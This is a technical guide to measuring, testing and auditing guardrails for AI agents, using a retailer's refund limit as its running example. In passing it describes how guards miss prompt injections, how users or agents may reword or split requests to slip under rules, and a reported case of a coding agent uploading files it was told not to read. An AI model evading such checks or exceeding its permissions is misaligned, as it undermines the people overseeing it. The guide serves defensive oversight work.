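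Pal and colleagues conclude that a blocklist adds nothing useful to an allowlist, but that depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. In their test, adding the blocklist caught 27 more violations and wrongly blocked 46 more legitimate messages. At those rates, if only 1% of a million messages broke the rules, the guard would catch about 270 more violations and wrongly block about 45,000 more legitimate messages. That many wrongful blocks would be far too many for a topic rule, though the trade-off might be acceptable for a few messages that could move large sums. Uber's own production system still keeps a shared blocklist of known attacks.

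Accuracy also varied by agent. With the refined allowlist, the guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of legitimate banking messages and 0.8% of legitimate travel messages. It caught 98.4% of off-topic messages to the banking agent but only 85.6% of those to the Slack agent.

A larger reservation is that the labels came from the same allowlists the guard received, so the test measures how well the model applies a list. If the list omits something customers legitimately need, such as a question about a gift receipt, the guard and the label will both be wrong, and the test will count the refusal as correct. The baseline also had to guess at boundaries that the other versions were given.

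The refinement raises a similar worry, since the researchers improved the list by looking at errors on the test. To check this, they split PAGE into parts and scored each version of the list on messages they had not used to develop it. In the three-way split, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then 96.7%, so the improvement was not just memorisation. The last revision cut the false approval rate from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised the false block rate from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each version was tested on a different third of the messages, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

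PAGE has another 180 messages that mix a legitimate request with something off-topic or malicious. For example, a shop customer might ask for a refund on a kettle and a pancake recipe in the same message. The guard blocked 92.2% of these mixed messages. Its false block rate over the whole test stays at 3.6% if blocking them counts as correct, but rises to 17.1% if it counts as a mistake. A retailer therefore can't interpret a false block rate without knowing how the testers labelled such messages.

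### What Uber's time limit cost

Uber wanted nine out of ten guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Uber had to call over the internet, could not reliably meet that limit. The researchers then compared five models that they could run on their own servers, using requests to one production agent:

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved | Median time |
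|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which let through the most attacks of the five models but also made the fewest false blocks. That choice makes sense if nearly all traffic is legitimate. But Qwen3-VL-30B let through half as many attacks and was only a little worse on legitimate requests, and Uber gave up that protection to save 55 milliseconds.

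The chosen model is fast for its size because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It also answers with a single token, and about 93% of its input is the same across requests, so the server can reuse earlier work. When Pal and colleagues tested it on one processor, the median time rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds as they raised the load from 5 to 50 requests a second. Even at the highest load, nine out of ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. At 30 or more requests a second, the slowest 1% took longer than 100 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

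Uber reports a false block rate below 1% and a false approval rate below 2% in live use, but does not give the number of cases behind either figure. If 1% of messages broke the rules, rates at those limits would mean that about half of all blocks were wrong. Uber also rejects the 2.1% of requests that are too long for the guard before the model reads them. The false block rate presumably excludes these requests, since it would be hard to keep below 1% if they were counted.

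To estimate the live rates, Uber has a stronger model judge production messages without seeing the guard's decisions. People then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Pal and colleagues warn that a disagreement between two models does not by itself mean that either made an error. These rates do not apply when people deliberately reword a message to get it past the guard, and guards generally catch fewer such messages.

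### Guard models on a company's own rules

Many companies would rather download a ready-made guard model than write instructions for a general one. Llama Guard and some other guard models with fixed lists of harms do badly on business rules. Hoover and colleagues compared several guards on six safety tests and on DynaBench, their own set of 543 conversations with custom policies. GuardReasoner-8B had the highest average F1 on the safety tests, 81.5%, but scored only 22.0% on DynaBench.

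*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found the same on PolicyGuardBench, which pairs records of web agents' actions with rules such as "do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". Four generations of Llama Guard and three sizes of Google's ShieldGemma all had an accuracy between 42% and 58%. About 58% of the pairs involve no violation, so a program that always answered "no violation" would match the best of these models. Llama Guard 2 gave that answer for nearly every pair, while the other versions of Llama Guard flagged nearly every pair as a violation.

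Fixed-list guards can still work where a company's rules resemble what they were trained on. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a curated set, with a false block rate of 9%, but only 54% of prompt injections aimed at agents, with a false block rate of 10%.

Guards trained to read the company's policy do much better, though each tends to look best on its own developers' test. Feng and colleagues ran their AdaGuard and several other models on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, their own set of 1,000 examples, most of them records of agents' actions. The false block rates below follow from the precision and recall they published:

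| Model | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught | AdaptiveSafety: false block rate | DynaBench: violations caught | DynaBench: false block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 26.2% | 8.4% | 2.25% | 0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.0% | 44.8% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8% | 41.6% | 74.9% | 9.1% |
| Jev | 88.2% | 23.4% | 71.9% | 5.1% |

Qwen3Guard, a fixed-list model, caught 6 of the 267 violations in DynaBench. It received the policy as background but still applied its own list of harms. Feng and colleagues built AdaGuard by further training models from the same family, so the gap between the first and third rows shows the effect of that training.

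Among the models that a company can run itself, DynaGuard had the highest accuracy on its own test, DynaBench, and AdaGuard had the highest on its own, AdaptiveSafety. Each model's advantage on its own test was mainly that it wrongly blocked fewer compliant examples. AdaGuard wrongly blocked 3.2% of them on AdaptiveSafety and 21.4% on DynaBench, while DynaGuard wrongly blocked 9.1% on DynaBench and 44.8% on AdaptiveSafety. DynaGuard's false blocks fit the result of the *LPG* test, in which it often kept flagging conversations after the researchers had deleted the rules those conversations broke. GPT-5.2 and Jev, two hosted models, did slightly better than DynaGuard on DynaBench, but they also wrongly blocked far more on AdaptiveSafety.

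The same pattern appears with Wen and colleagues' guard, PolicyGuard-4B. It scored 90.1% on PolicyGuardBench, close to the 90.5% of Llama 3.3, a general 70-billion-parameter model, and PolicyGuard-4B took less than a tenth of the time. When Shang and colleagues ran it on PolicyGym, their set of tool calls, it let a violation through in 32.5% of the sessions that contained one. Their own guard had the lowest rate of those compared.

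A retailer choosing between these models should therefore expect worse results than the published ones, especially more false blocks, until it has tried them on its own conversations. Two other findings suggest what to include in that trial. On *SafePyramid*, policy-reading guard models kept up with general models only on the simplest level and did much worse once rules depended on one another, such as when one rule creates an exception to another. A different project called *PolicyGuard*, which stops coding agents from leaking data, measured how much the written policy contributes. One model scored 96.8% with the full policy, 64.6% with a one-line version and 61.4% with irrelevant text of similar length.

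Image guards, too, can score decently while hardly using the policy, because a guard that blocks anything risky-looking is right whenever the policy forbids the image. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images, nearly all of which some policies in the test allow and others forbid. One specialised guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had an F1 of 59.2% but scored only 3.2% on a second measure, which gives credit only when the guard changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes.

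### When the labels are wrong

All these scores measure agreement with labels, so a guard can be right and still be marked wrong if the label is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of contract checks in which a data import bug labelled records "compliant" whenever a particular text was missing, even where a reviewer's comment described a violation. When an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, the evaluation counted the report as a false alarm. In another suite of 47 contract cases, one case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation. No correct check could pass that case, so a perfect score on the suite would have been a warning sign.

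To build PolicyGuardBench, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the rules, labelled some of the pairs by hand and used another language model, gpt-oss-120B, to label the rest in the same way. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time. Several guards and general models score around 90% on this test, so a one-point difference between two of them means very little.

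Shang and colleagues then examined how many of the 12,000 test pairs a reader could decide from the information that the guard receives. For 4,640 pairs (39%), that information was enough to decide, and the answer matched the label. For another 207, it pointed to the opposite answer. Many of the rest lacked the necessary facts. For example, a rule may forbid submitting a form before filling in the mandatory fields, but the record of clicks doesn't show which fields were mandatory. The test set also included 49 pairs that had the same input as another pair but a different label.

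The guard that Shang and colleagues trained scored 90.8% on all 12,000 pairs and 97.0% on the 4,640 in which a clear reading matches the label. Of the 505 violations it missed, 502 were outside the 4,640, so most of its apparent misses were cases where the guard lacked the facts or the label was doubtful. However, selecting pairs this way favours easy cases.

The guard still agreed with the label on 87% of the pairs outside that group, which is odd if many of those pairs can't be decided. Language models may make similar guesses when facts are missing. If so, part of a guard's score on PolicyGuardBench measures how closely the guard resembles the model that wrote the labels.

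Other test sets have had lighter checks. Three people reviewed 25 of DynaBench's 543 test examples. They agreed with one another on all 25 and with the label on 24. PolicyGym includes only test cases that a person approved, and a later blind review of 100 sessions matched 98 of the labels.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports worse results for two older safety datasets, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, both of which Hoover and colleagues used to train DynaGuard. Three auditors unanimously overturned 14.7% of the labels they audited in BeaverTails and 14.4% in ToxicChat. The error rate across the full datasets could be much lower, because the audit concentrated on items whose labels contradicted the output of CourtGuard's own model, and the auditors were judging that model's reasoning.

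### What accuracy means for a policy engine

A policy engine needs a different kind of measurement because it repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds of $500 or more, but its programmer mistakenly allows refunds of exactly $500 without approval. If three refunds in every thousand are for exactly $500, the engine gives the wrong decision on 0.3% of refunds. Calling it 99.7% accurate would be misleading, because it gets every $500 refund wrong, and a customer who discovers this can ask for exactly $500 each time. A random sample of a few hundred refunds could easily miss the error because it contains no refunds of that amount.

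The engine can also apply a correct rule to wrong facts, such as an amount sent without its currency or an outdated account status. The retailer has to check that the rule matches what the company meant and that the facts match their source systems. Neither check produces a single accuracy figure.

PolicyGym suggests how much accuracy a company loses when it uses a guard model for rules that code could enforce. Its policies cover ten kinds of restriction, including limits on amounts, forbidden hours and access to other people's records. Shang and colleagues point out that a program can enforce such a policy once somebody has encoded its conditions and the necessary facts are available before the action runs. They train their guard for companies that have only the written text. They did not compare it with a complete set of coded rules, but such rules should score close to 100%, because the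 test includes only cases that a rule-checking program could decide. After ten rounds of training, the guard still let a violation through in about one in twelve of the sessions that contained one.

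## How is a policy change tested before it is enforced?

Suppose refund fraud rises and the retailer lowers the limit for unapproved refunds from $500 to $300. The programmer has to change the limit in more than one place. In the Rego file, 500 appears in both `allow` and `needs_supervisor`. In the Dogwood version, it appears in the permit for small refunds and in the permit for approved ones. If the programmer changes only the permit for small refunds, a $400 refund needs approval but is still too small for a supervisor to approve, so the customer can't get it. The system prompt may also still include a promise to customers of automatic refunds below $500.

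### Review and automatic checks on the file

The programmer usually proposes the change in a pull request, which shows colleagues the old and new lines before the edit is merged into the main version. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can stop a pull request from merging until its author completes a checklist. The default checklist includes security, privacy and legal review, according to *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026). The software counts ticked boxes and can't verify that a lawyer has read the change.

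Software can find mistakes in a policy file's syntax and structure. mosiddi gives the example of a typo in a YAML policy that disables every deny rule, leaving the agent unprotected until someone notices. The toolkit's `validate-policy` check runs when a programmer commits a change, and looks for missing fields, invalid operators and a broken structure. The `lint-policy` command also reports outdated field names and conflicting rules, according to the GitHub pull request that added it. Editing a file on GitHub's website bypasses the commit check, so the toolkit validates policies again on the server.

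By default, the commit check covers only YAML and JSON files with "polic" in their names. If the retailer calls its file `refund-limits.yaml`, the check skips it.

AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes a `validationMode` setting for Cedar policies in AgentCore. The default, `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, rejects a policy if the analyser finds any problem. AWS advises against using the alternative, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, in production unless the company understands the findings. AWS's *Policy create and update* adds that the analysis covers the new policy together with all existing policies in the engine.

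A release script can easily miss a rejected policy because AgentCore returns the status `CREATING` before it validates the policy. In AWS's example, a policy that names a nonexistent tool ends up as `CREATE_FAILED`, which a script can detect only by checking the status again.

None of these checks would object if the programmer typed 3000 instead of 300.

### Three unit tests

A unit test runs a rule on an invented request and compares the decision with the expected one. For the Rego version of the retailer's rule, three tests could be:

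```rego
package refunds_test

import data.refunds

clear := {"account_status": "clear"}
review := {"account_status": "under_review"}

test_just_below_limit if {
    request := {"action": "process_refund", "amount": 299.99, "caller": clear}
    refunds.allow with input as request
}

test_exact_limit if {
    request := {"action": "process_refund", "amount": 300, "caller": clear}
    refunds.needs_supervisor with input as request
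    not refunds.allow with input as request
}

test_account_under_review if {
    request := {"action": "process_refund", "amount": 120, "caller": review}
    not refunds.allow with input as request
    not refunds.needs_supervisor with input as request
}
```

The keyword `with` puts the invented request in place of a real one. The second test checks that a $300 refund goes to a supervisor and does not go through without one. The third test checks that the edit hasn't damaged the fraud rule, and does not involve the new limit.

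The programmer runs the tests with the command `opa test`. Here is what they would report for several versions of the policy file:

| Version of the file | $299.99 | $300 | Account under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet edited | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Only `allow` edited | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| `amount <= 300` in `allow` | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 30 typed instead of 300 in both rules | Fail | Pass | Pass |
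| `not under_review` deleted from `allow` | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The test at exactly $300 catches three of the five faulty versions, including the one that leaves $400 refunds unresolved. Running the tests before the edit also helps, because a test that already passes on the old file can't show that the limit has changed.

According to Open Policy Agent's *opa-test*, the test command runs rules whose names begin with `test_`, and programmers can skip an unfinished test by starting its name with `todo_`. A rule called `exact_limit_test` would therefore never run as a test, and the results would look much as if it had passed.

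Tests can also replace stored data and functions with stand-ins, as Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* explains. The retailer could test its approval rule with an invented list of supervisors, although that test wouldn't reveal that the real list still includes someone who left in March.

A rule that depends on earlier events needs a sequence of requests as its test. AWS publishes small tables of such sequences with the expected decisions, and the retailer could write its own:

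| Sequence in one session | Expected decision on the refund |
|---|---|
| $400 refund, no approval | Deny |
| Approval of $400, then $400 refund | Allow |
| Approval of $400, then $450 refund | Deny |

The second row fails if the programmer forgot to lower the limit in the approval rule. It can also fail when the rule is correct, because there is a short delay between the approval tool finishing and AgentCore recording the approval. A refund that the test script sends immediately may be refused, so the script should wait for the approval to be recorded.

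### The same verdict in every programming language

The retailer might run its website agent in Node and its telephone agent in Python, with one Agent Control Specification (ACS) manifest for both. The $300 rule should then produce the same verdict for both agents. Microsoft demonstrates this with an agent that must not email outsiders. A Python program and a Node program load the same manifest and submit the same email, and both get `deny`. Microsoft also maintains conformance tests, which feed fixed snapshots to the .NET and Rust versions of ACS and fail if the verdicts differ.

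All the versions share a core written in Rust, so they are unlikely to treat a refund of exactly $300 differently. Mistakes are more likely where each language's code passes data to the core. If one program sent the amount as the text `"120"` instead of the number 120, Rego would treat it as greater than 300, because it ranks all text above all numbers, and a supervisor would have to approve a $120 refund. Microsoft's tests can't catch this error because they start from snapshots that are already correct, but the retailer can catch it by running its own $299.99 and $300 cases through both agents' software.

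### Replaying past refunds

Unit tests cover cases that somebody thought of. To find others, the retailer can run the old and new policies on last month's refund requests and list the decisions that changed. The toolkit has a command for single decisions, `policy-evaluate`, which takes a policy file and a request in JSON and returns the decision and the rule that produced it. A short script could call it twice for each recorded refund. Suppose the retailer had 10,000 refund requests:

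| Amount | Requests | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $300 | 9,200 | Allow | Allow |
| $300 to $499.99 | 600 | Allow | Supervisor |
| $500 or more | 200 | Supervisor | Supervisor |

Supervisors would handle 800 approvals a month instead of 200. At three minutes each, the extra 600 would take 30 hours a month, so the retailer may want to reconsider the limit before enforcing it.

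Replay can also reveal mistakes in the edit. Every changed decision should be in the middle row. If the decision on a $40 refund also changed, the programmer accidentally altered something else, and that case is the one to read first.

The replay's accuracy depends on what was stored with each request. If the log doesn't include each customer's account status at the time, the script has to use today's status and will give some wrong answers. For a rule that depends on the session's history, the script also has to replay each session's events in order.

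### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, AgentCore records a policy's decisions on live requests without applying them. Kanno (2025) tried this with a $1,000 refund limit during the service's preview, as described in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*. A $500 refund and a $2,000 refund both succeeded and looked the same in the ordinary logs. The `DENY` for the larger refund appeared only in the traces, which are more detailed records that the company has to switch on.

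Kanno put the whole policy engine in log-only mode. If the retailer tested its new limit this way, the existing $500 limit and the fraud rule would stop working during the test. AWS now also offers log-only mode for single policies, so the retailer can observe the new rule while the engine stays in `ENFORCE` mode and applies the rest. A programmer has to set this explicitly, because a new policy without an `enforcementMode` is `ACTIVE`, and AgentCore enforces it within seconds.

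For each log-only policy, AgentCore counts the requests that matched it (`LogOnlyMatches`) and those whose decision would have changed if the policy had been active (`LogOnlyDecisionFlips`). AWS calls the second number the key signal for promotion, and says that if it stays at zero, promoting the policy won't block current traffic.

The obvious way to test the new limit would produce a misleading zero. If the retailer adds a log-only `permit` for refunds under $300, it can never change a decision, because the active `permit` already allows everything under $500. The team might see weeks of zeros, replace the old rule with the new one and find supervisors flooded with requests. To measure the effect, the retailer has to write the change as a prohibition:

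```cedar
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount >= 300 && context.input.amount < 500 };
```

In log-only mode, this policy counts the refunds that currently go through without a supervisor but would need one under the new limit. Without the $500 upper bound, it would also count larger refunds that supervisors have already approved.

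The retailer shouldn't then activate this policy. A `forbid` overrides every `permit`, so it would block a $400 refund even with a supervisor's approval. The retailer uses this policy only for measurement, and makes the real change by putting new numbers in the two `permit` rules. Because the enforced text differs from the text it observed, the retailer has a good reason to run the unit tests again.

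### Disagreement is not an error rate

The 600 refunds changed as intended, and they aren't mistakes under either policy. With a guard model, however, a changed decision could be an improvement or a new mistake, and someone has to read the message to find out which.

Suppose the retailer rewrites the prompt for its topic check and runs the new version in the background on 50,000 messages. The two versions disagree on 400, and an employee labels each of them:

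| | Messages | On topic | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version blocks | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Only the old version blocks | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The new version adds 120 false blocks and removes 70. It adds 30 false approvals and removes 180:

```
change in false blocks      = 120 −  70 =  +50
change in false approvals   =  30 − 180 = −150
change in all errors        =  50 − 150 = −100
```

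The new version makes fewer mistakes overall than the old one but turns away 50 more customers with legitimate questions. The retailer can work this out by reading only the 400 messages on which the versions disagree, because on the other 49,600 both are right or both are wrong. To estimate how often the new version wrongly blocks or wrongly approves a message, the retailer would also need to label a sample of the messages on which the versions agree, since some of those may be shared mistakes.

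AWS recommends a similar process for choosing a classifier's threshold. A company first runs the classifier in log-only mode for days or weeks, then tests possible thresholds on labelled messages. If it has no labels, it reads samples of messages with high scores, low scores and uncertain scores of about 0.4 to 0.7. The default threshold for violent content is 0.2, which is below that uncertain range, so a company considering that default should also read messages that score around 0.2.

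AWS also describes the log inconsistently. In one place it says that the policy emits a score for every request, and in another that the metric covers matched policies. If only matches count, a trial threshold of 0.7 would hide every score below it. A very low trial threshold avoids this problem without blocking anyone, because the policy isn't being enforced yet.

### What changes when blocking begins

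Log-only mode records how customers and agents behave when no request is refused, so it can't show how they will respond to enforcement. After the retailer enforces the $300 limit, some customers will ask for $299. The agent may split a $400 refund into two, retry it or send it for approval. Refusals lead to new requests, as when the agents in Palumbo and colleagues' drug-database test registered and tried again. Log-only mode also can't show how long customers will wait for an approval, because it sends no requests to supervisors.

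The retailer can enforce the change gradually to see its effects on a smaller scale. It could lower the limit to $450 for a week before going to $300, or start with customers in one country if the login token includes the country. Meanwhile, it can watch the approval queue, the number of abandoned chats and the number of refunds just under the limit. A sudden cluster of refunds at $299 would suggest that people, or the agent, have learned to avoid the rule.

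The order of the edits also matters. AWS says a policy change takes effect within a few seconds, and the retailer has two rules to change. If it lowers the limit for small refunds first, no rule permits a $400 refund, even with approval, until the approval rule is extended. Extending the approval rule first avoids this gap. With Dogwood rules, each update also ends the open sessions.

### Rolling back

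AgentCore can move an active policy back to log-only mode without deleting it. This works well for a `forbid` that blocks too much, but doing it to a `permit` removes the permission that the rule grants. If the retailer moves its new rule for refunds under $300 to log-only mode, default deny blocks all of those refunds. To return to the old $500 limit, the retailer has to restore the rule's previous text, which is easy if that text is in version control and the programmer has practised the steps.

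Switching the entire engine to log-only mode would also let refunds go through again, but the engine would no longer enforce the fraud rule. No rollback reverses the refusals the agent has already issued, so someone has to find those customers in the log and write to them.

### Trying the forbidden action

A rule can pass every test and still not apply to part of the system. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support that had to verify authorisation before it opened sensitive records. The check for deposit accounts was correct and had its own tests. Programmers later added services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records, but those services never called the check.

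Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from a written requirement and runs them against the agent. On 72 prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 6%, a difference of only one or two prompts, while a Rego rule covering all the services reduced it to zero. Microsoft was testing its own tools on synthetic conversations, so the percentages are weak evidence about other agents. Such gaps are common, and the retailer would have the same one if it launched a gift-card refund tool and forgot the limit.

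The most direct test is to attempt something forbidden on the deployed system. Roy and Narang recommend this for coding agents in *AI Agent Governance*, a guide that Docker published in November 2026. They describe four controls in Docker's product, covering network access, files, credentials and tools, and test the first two with a demonstration for a bank administrator. Docker sells the product, so the guide is better evidence for the method than for how well the controls work.

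Roy and Narang also recount a case from July 2026 that shows why teams need to test what a setting does. A researcher known as Cereblab planted fake secrets in a code repository and recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent. The secrets appeared in a background upload, which included files the researcher had told the agent not to read and continued after the researcher turned off the option "Improve the model". The agent's developer has since disabled these uploads.

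After the retailer releases the $300 limit, an employee can use a test account to request a $300 refund on a dummy order through the live agent. The employee should check the payment system as well as the agent's reply, because an agent can refuse a refund in its reply after the payment has gone through. A second request for $299 should succeed. Without this second test, the refusal might only mean that the gateway is broken. Jinno's classifier rule, for instance, had the status `ACTIVE` while the gateway refused even harmless requests to one provider's model.

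The employee should repeat both requests through every channel, including the telephone agent, and a programmer should try the payment system directly with the agent's credentials.

The toolkit's `agt verify` command can check part of this automatically, but only in evidence mode. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*, the basic mode tests whether ten software components are present, so a company can get an "A" and 100% coverage for installing the toolkit without loading any policies. In evidence mode, the command reads a file, produced by the running deployment, that lists the loaded policies, the registered tools and whether the engine denies by default. With `--strict`, the command fails if that evidence is missing or weak. This would catch a deployment with no policy file, but not one whose policy file still has the $500 limit.

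### Retesting a guard model whose policy hasn't changed

The accuracy of the retailer's topic rule can change even if the rule itself stays the same. The provider may replace the model that judges messages, or a programmer may reword the prompt around the rule or adjust the threshold. The agent may also change. If the retailer adds Spanish or starts attaching the order record to each message, the guard model receives text unlike anything in the original test.

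Microsoft's advice is to freeze a set of test cases and run every version on the same ones. The set should include legitimate requests, as its second experiment with the bank agent shows. This time the problem was customers who claimed an authority they didn't have, and Microsoft compared two remedies on 120 new cases:

| Version | Gave in to false authority | Mishandled legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
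| Hardened prompt | 0% | 47% |
| Classifier | 0% | 27% |

The two remedies would have scored the same on a test containing only attacks. The original agent also mishandled 27% of legitimate requests, so the classifier did no extra harm, but a real bank would be unlikely to accept either figure.

The retailer should run each case several times, because Jinno's threatening sentence got through once in four attempts. It should also add cases from recent traffic, because programmers who keep correcting a prompt until it passes the same 120 messages may end up with one that works poorly on other messages.

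## What record does each decision leave, and what can an auditor learn from it?

A customer may complain about a refused refund months later, or an auditor may select it for review. By then, the retailer may have changed the $500 limit, and the programmer who wrote the rule may have left. The auditor has to rely on the decision log, which records what the software checked, which policy version it used, and the result.

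### The log entry for a blocked refund

Suppose a customer whose account is under fraud review asks for $120 back, and the retailer's Rego policy refuses. In the format described in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, a shortened entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T14:07:31.482Z",
  "decision_id": "7f31c9e2",
  "requested_by": "10.0.4.17:50112",
  "path": "refunds/allow",
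  "input": {
    "action": "process_refund",
    "orderId": "60114",
    "amount": 120,
    "caller": {
      "id": "customer-2290",
      "account_status": "under_review"
    }
  },
  "bundles": { "retail": { "revision": "9c41e7a" } },
  "ids": ["fraud-hold"],
  "result": false,
  "metrics": { "timer_server_handler_ns": 400000 }
}
```

| Information | Field | What an auditor can use it for |
|---|---|---|
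| Time | `timestamp` | Finding the matching chat and payment records |
| Caller | `input.caller` | Identifying the customer |
| Action | `input.action` | Seeing what the agent tried to do |
| Input | `input` | Running the decision again |
| Policy version | `revision` | Finding the exact rules in force at that moment |
| Rule that applied | `ids` | Explaining the refusal |
| Result | `result` | Comparing the decision with what happened next |
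| Latency | `metrics` | Spotting checks that came close to timing out (this one took 0.4 milliseconds) |

Two fields are easy to misread. `requested_by` holds the network address of the program that requested the decision, so the customer's identity is in the entry only because the retailer's software included it in the input. `result` holds the engine's decision, not what happened afterwards. If the retailer's software paid the refund despite a denial, the entry would look the same.

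The `ids` field appears only if the policy's author has given the rules identifiers, and it lists only rules that the engine evaluated successfully. A $620 refund on the same account would probably fail the amount test before the engine reached the fraud rule, so `fraud-hold` could be missing even though the account was under review.

### What the common tools record

OPA's log is the most complete of the common records, but a company has to switch it on and choose where the entries go.

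For AgentCore, AWS advertises "every enforcement decision logged through CloudWatch metrics and logs" so that compliance teams can audit them. CloudWatch is Amazon's monitoring service. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as how many requests a policy matched in an hour, so it can't show what happened to order 60114. For that the company needs a trace, which follows one request through the software as a series of timed steps called spans. AWS publishes the policy spans only after the company has enabled traces for the gateway, and viewing them requires a one-time setup. If the company enables traces only after a complaint, it won't have the policy spans for the request in question.

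AgentCore's metrics are better for watching a classifier. For a rule in log-only mode, AWS records both the classifier's score and the threshold, so a team can notice when scores start to drift. AWS also emits a signal when the evaluation of log-only policies is incomplete, and a company should check for that signal before trusting a low count of matches.

NeMo Guardrails can record which rails ran on a message, whether one of them stopped it, how long each took and which calls it made to a language model. The company itself has to add the revision of its configuration folder. Without that, an auditor can tell that `self check input` blocked a message but not which version of the prompt the rail used.

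Companies that use several of these tools would like the records to look alike. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines shared names for the data in traces, metrics and logs. Its *Gen AI* lists the attributes for generative AI, which include an agent's name and identifier. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), releases up to May 2026 added details of tool calls, conventions for MCP and an event for evaluation results. A guard model's verdict could go into that event, but the history lists no new field for a policy version or an allow-or-deny decision.

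The field names may also change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that in late August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A retailer can use the conventions today but should store the version it used with its logs. Otherwise, a search for last year's refusals may fail if a field has been renamed.

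| Record | What it holds about a decision | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OPA decision log | Input, policy revision, result, time | Switch it on, and give rules identifiers |
| AgentCore metrics | Counts, scores and delays | Set up a way to view them |
| AgentCore traces | The decision on a single request | Enable them for the gateway |
| NeMo tracing | Which rails ran and which one stopped the message | Switch it on, and add the configuration's revision |
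| OpenTelemetry conventions | Shared names for model calls, tool calls and evaluations | Add its own fields for the policy version and decision |

### Four questions for an audit

"Did the guardrail work?" combines several questions, and the log helps with some more than others.

| Question | What the log contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the check run? | An entry for each decision, unless it was lost | A count of the same actions from another system |
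| Did anything go round the check? | Almost nothing | Records from the payment system |
| Did the engine apply the rule correctly? | The input, policy version and result | The old policy file and any data it used |
| Was the rule right? | Cases worth asking about | Someone who knows what the rule is for |

### Did the check run, and did anything go round it?

An entry shows that the engine made a decision. A missing entry is harder to interpret, because OPA can leave decisions out of the log. A company can cap the number of entries per second to avoid overwhelming the log server, and OPA discards the excess. If the cap is 100 and 250 refund requests arrive in one second, the log will be missing 150 decisions. OPA also sends entries in batches, so a crash can destroy any it hasn't sent yet.

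Companies can also discard log entries on purpose. One of Open Policy Agent's example rules drops the entry for every allowed request to a particular service. This saves a lot of storage, since most requests are legitimate. But an auditor looking for refunds that the retailer should have blocked needs the entries for allowed requests, and this rule keeps only the refusals for that service.

The remedy is to compare the log with a system that doesn't depend on it. OPA returns the `decision_id` along with each decision, so the retailer can store that identifier with the payment. Suppose its payment system made 9,740 refunds in a month:

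| Payments | Number |
|---|---|
| With a matching "allow" for the same order and amount | 9,731 |
| With a matching "deny" | 2 |
| With no log entry | 7 |

The two refunds in the middle row are the most alarming, because the engine denied them and the money went out anyway. The other seven may have bypassed the engine, or OPA may have lost their log entries. Somebody has to investigate each of the nine cases, which is a manageable number. An auditor could not have found them from the decision log alone.

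The comparison can also show that a correctly written approval rule isn't being enforced because of how a company has arranged its servers. An auditor who read only the policy file would miss this. AWS warns that AgentCore's history-based rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime that are in different Amazon accounts or Regions. If requests pass through other software, such as another company's gateway, that software has to forward an identity token or the rules won't be enforced.

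Payments are easy to reconcile because a retailer already counts them. Replies to customers are harder because the retailer would need its own count of messages sent. Even then, an email that an agent sent through an unapproved tool may not appear in any company system.

### Did the engine apply the rule correctly?

An auditor can check a deterministic rule's decision by replaying it. The auditor takes revision `9c41e7a` of the policy from version control, gives the engine the stored input and compares the new result with the logged one. For the $120 refund, both should be `false`. Replaying 10,000 refunds at 0.4 milliseconds each takes about four seconds, so the auditor can check all of them instead of a sample.

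An auditor can replay a decision only if the log contains everything the decision depended on. Some Rego policies look up facts while they run, for instance by calling another service, which may return a different result later. OPA can store the results of such calls in the log entry, but if that makes the entry too large to upload, OPA removes them and sends the rest. An auditor could still replay most refunds, but not those with results removed, which may well be the most complicated cases.

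Stored data causes a similar problem. The policy bundle's revision identifies the list of supervisors only if the list was part of the bundle. If another program loaded the list into OPA separately, the retailer needs its own history of who was a supervisor on which day.

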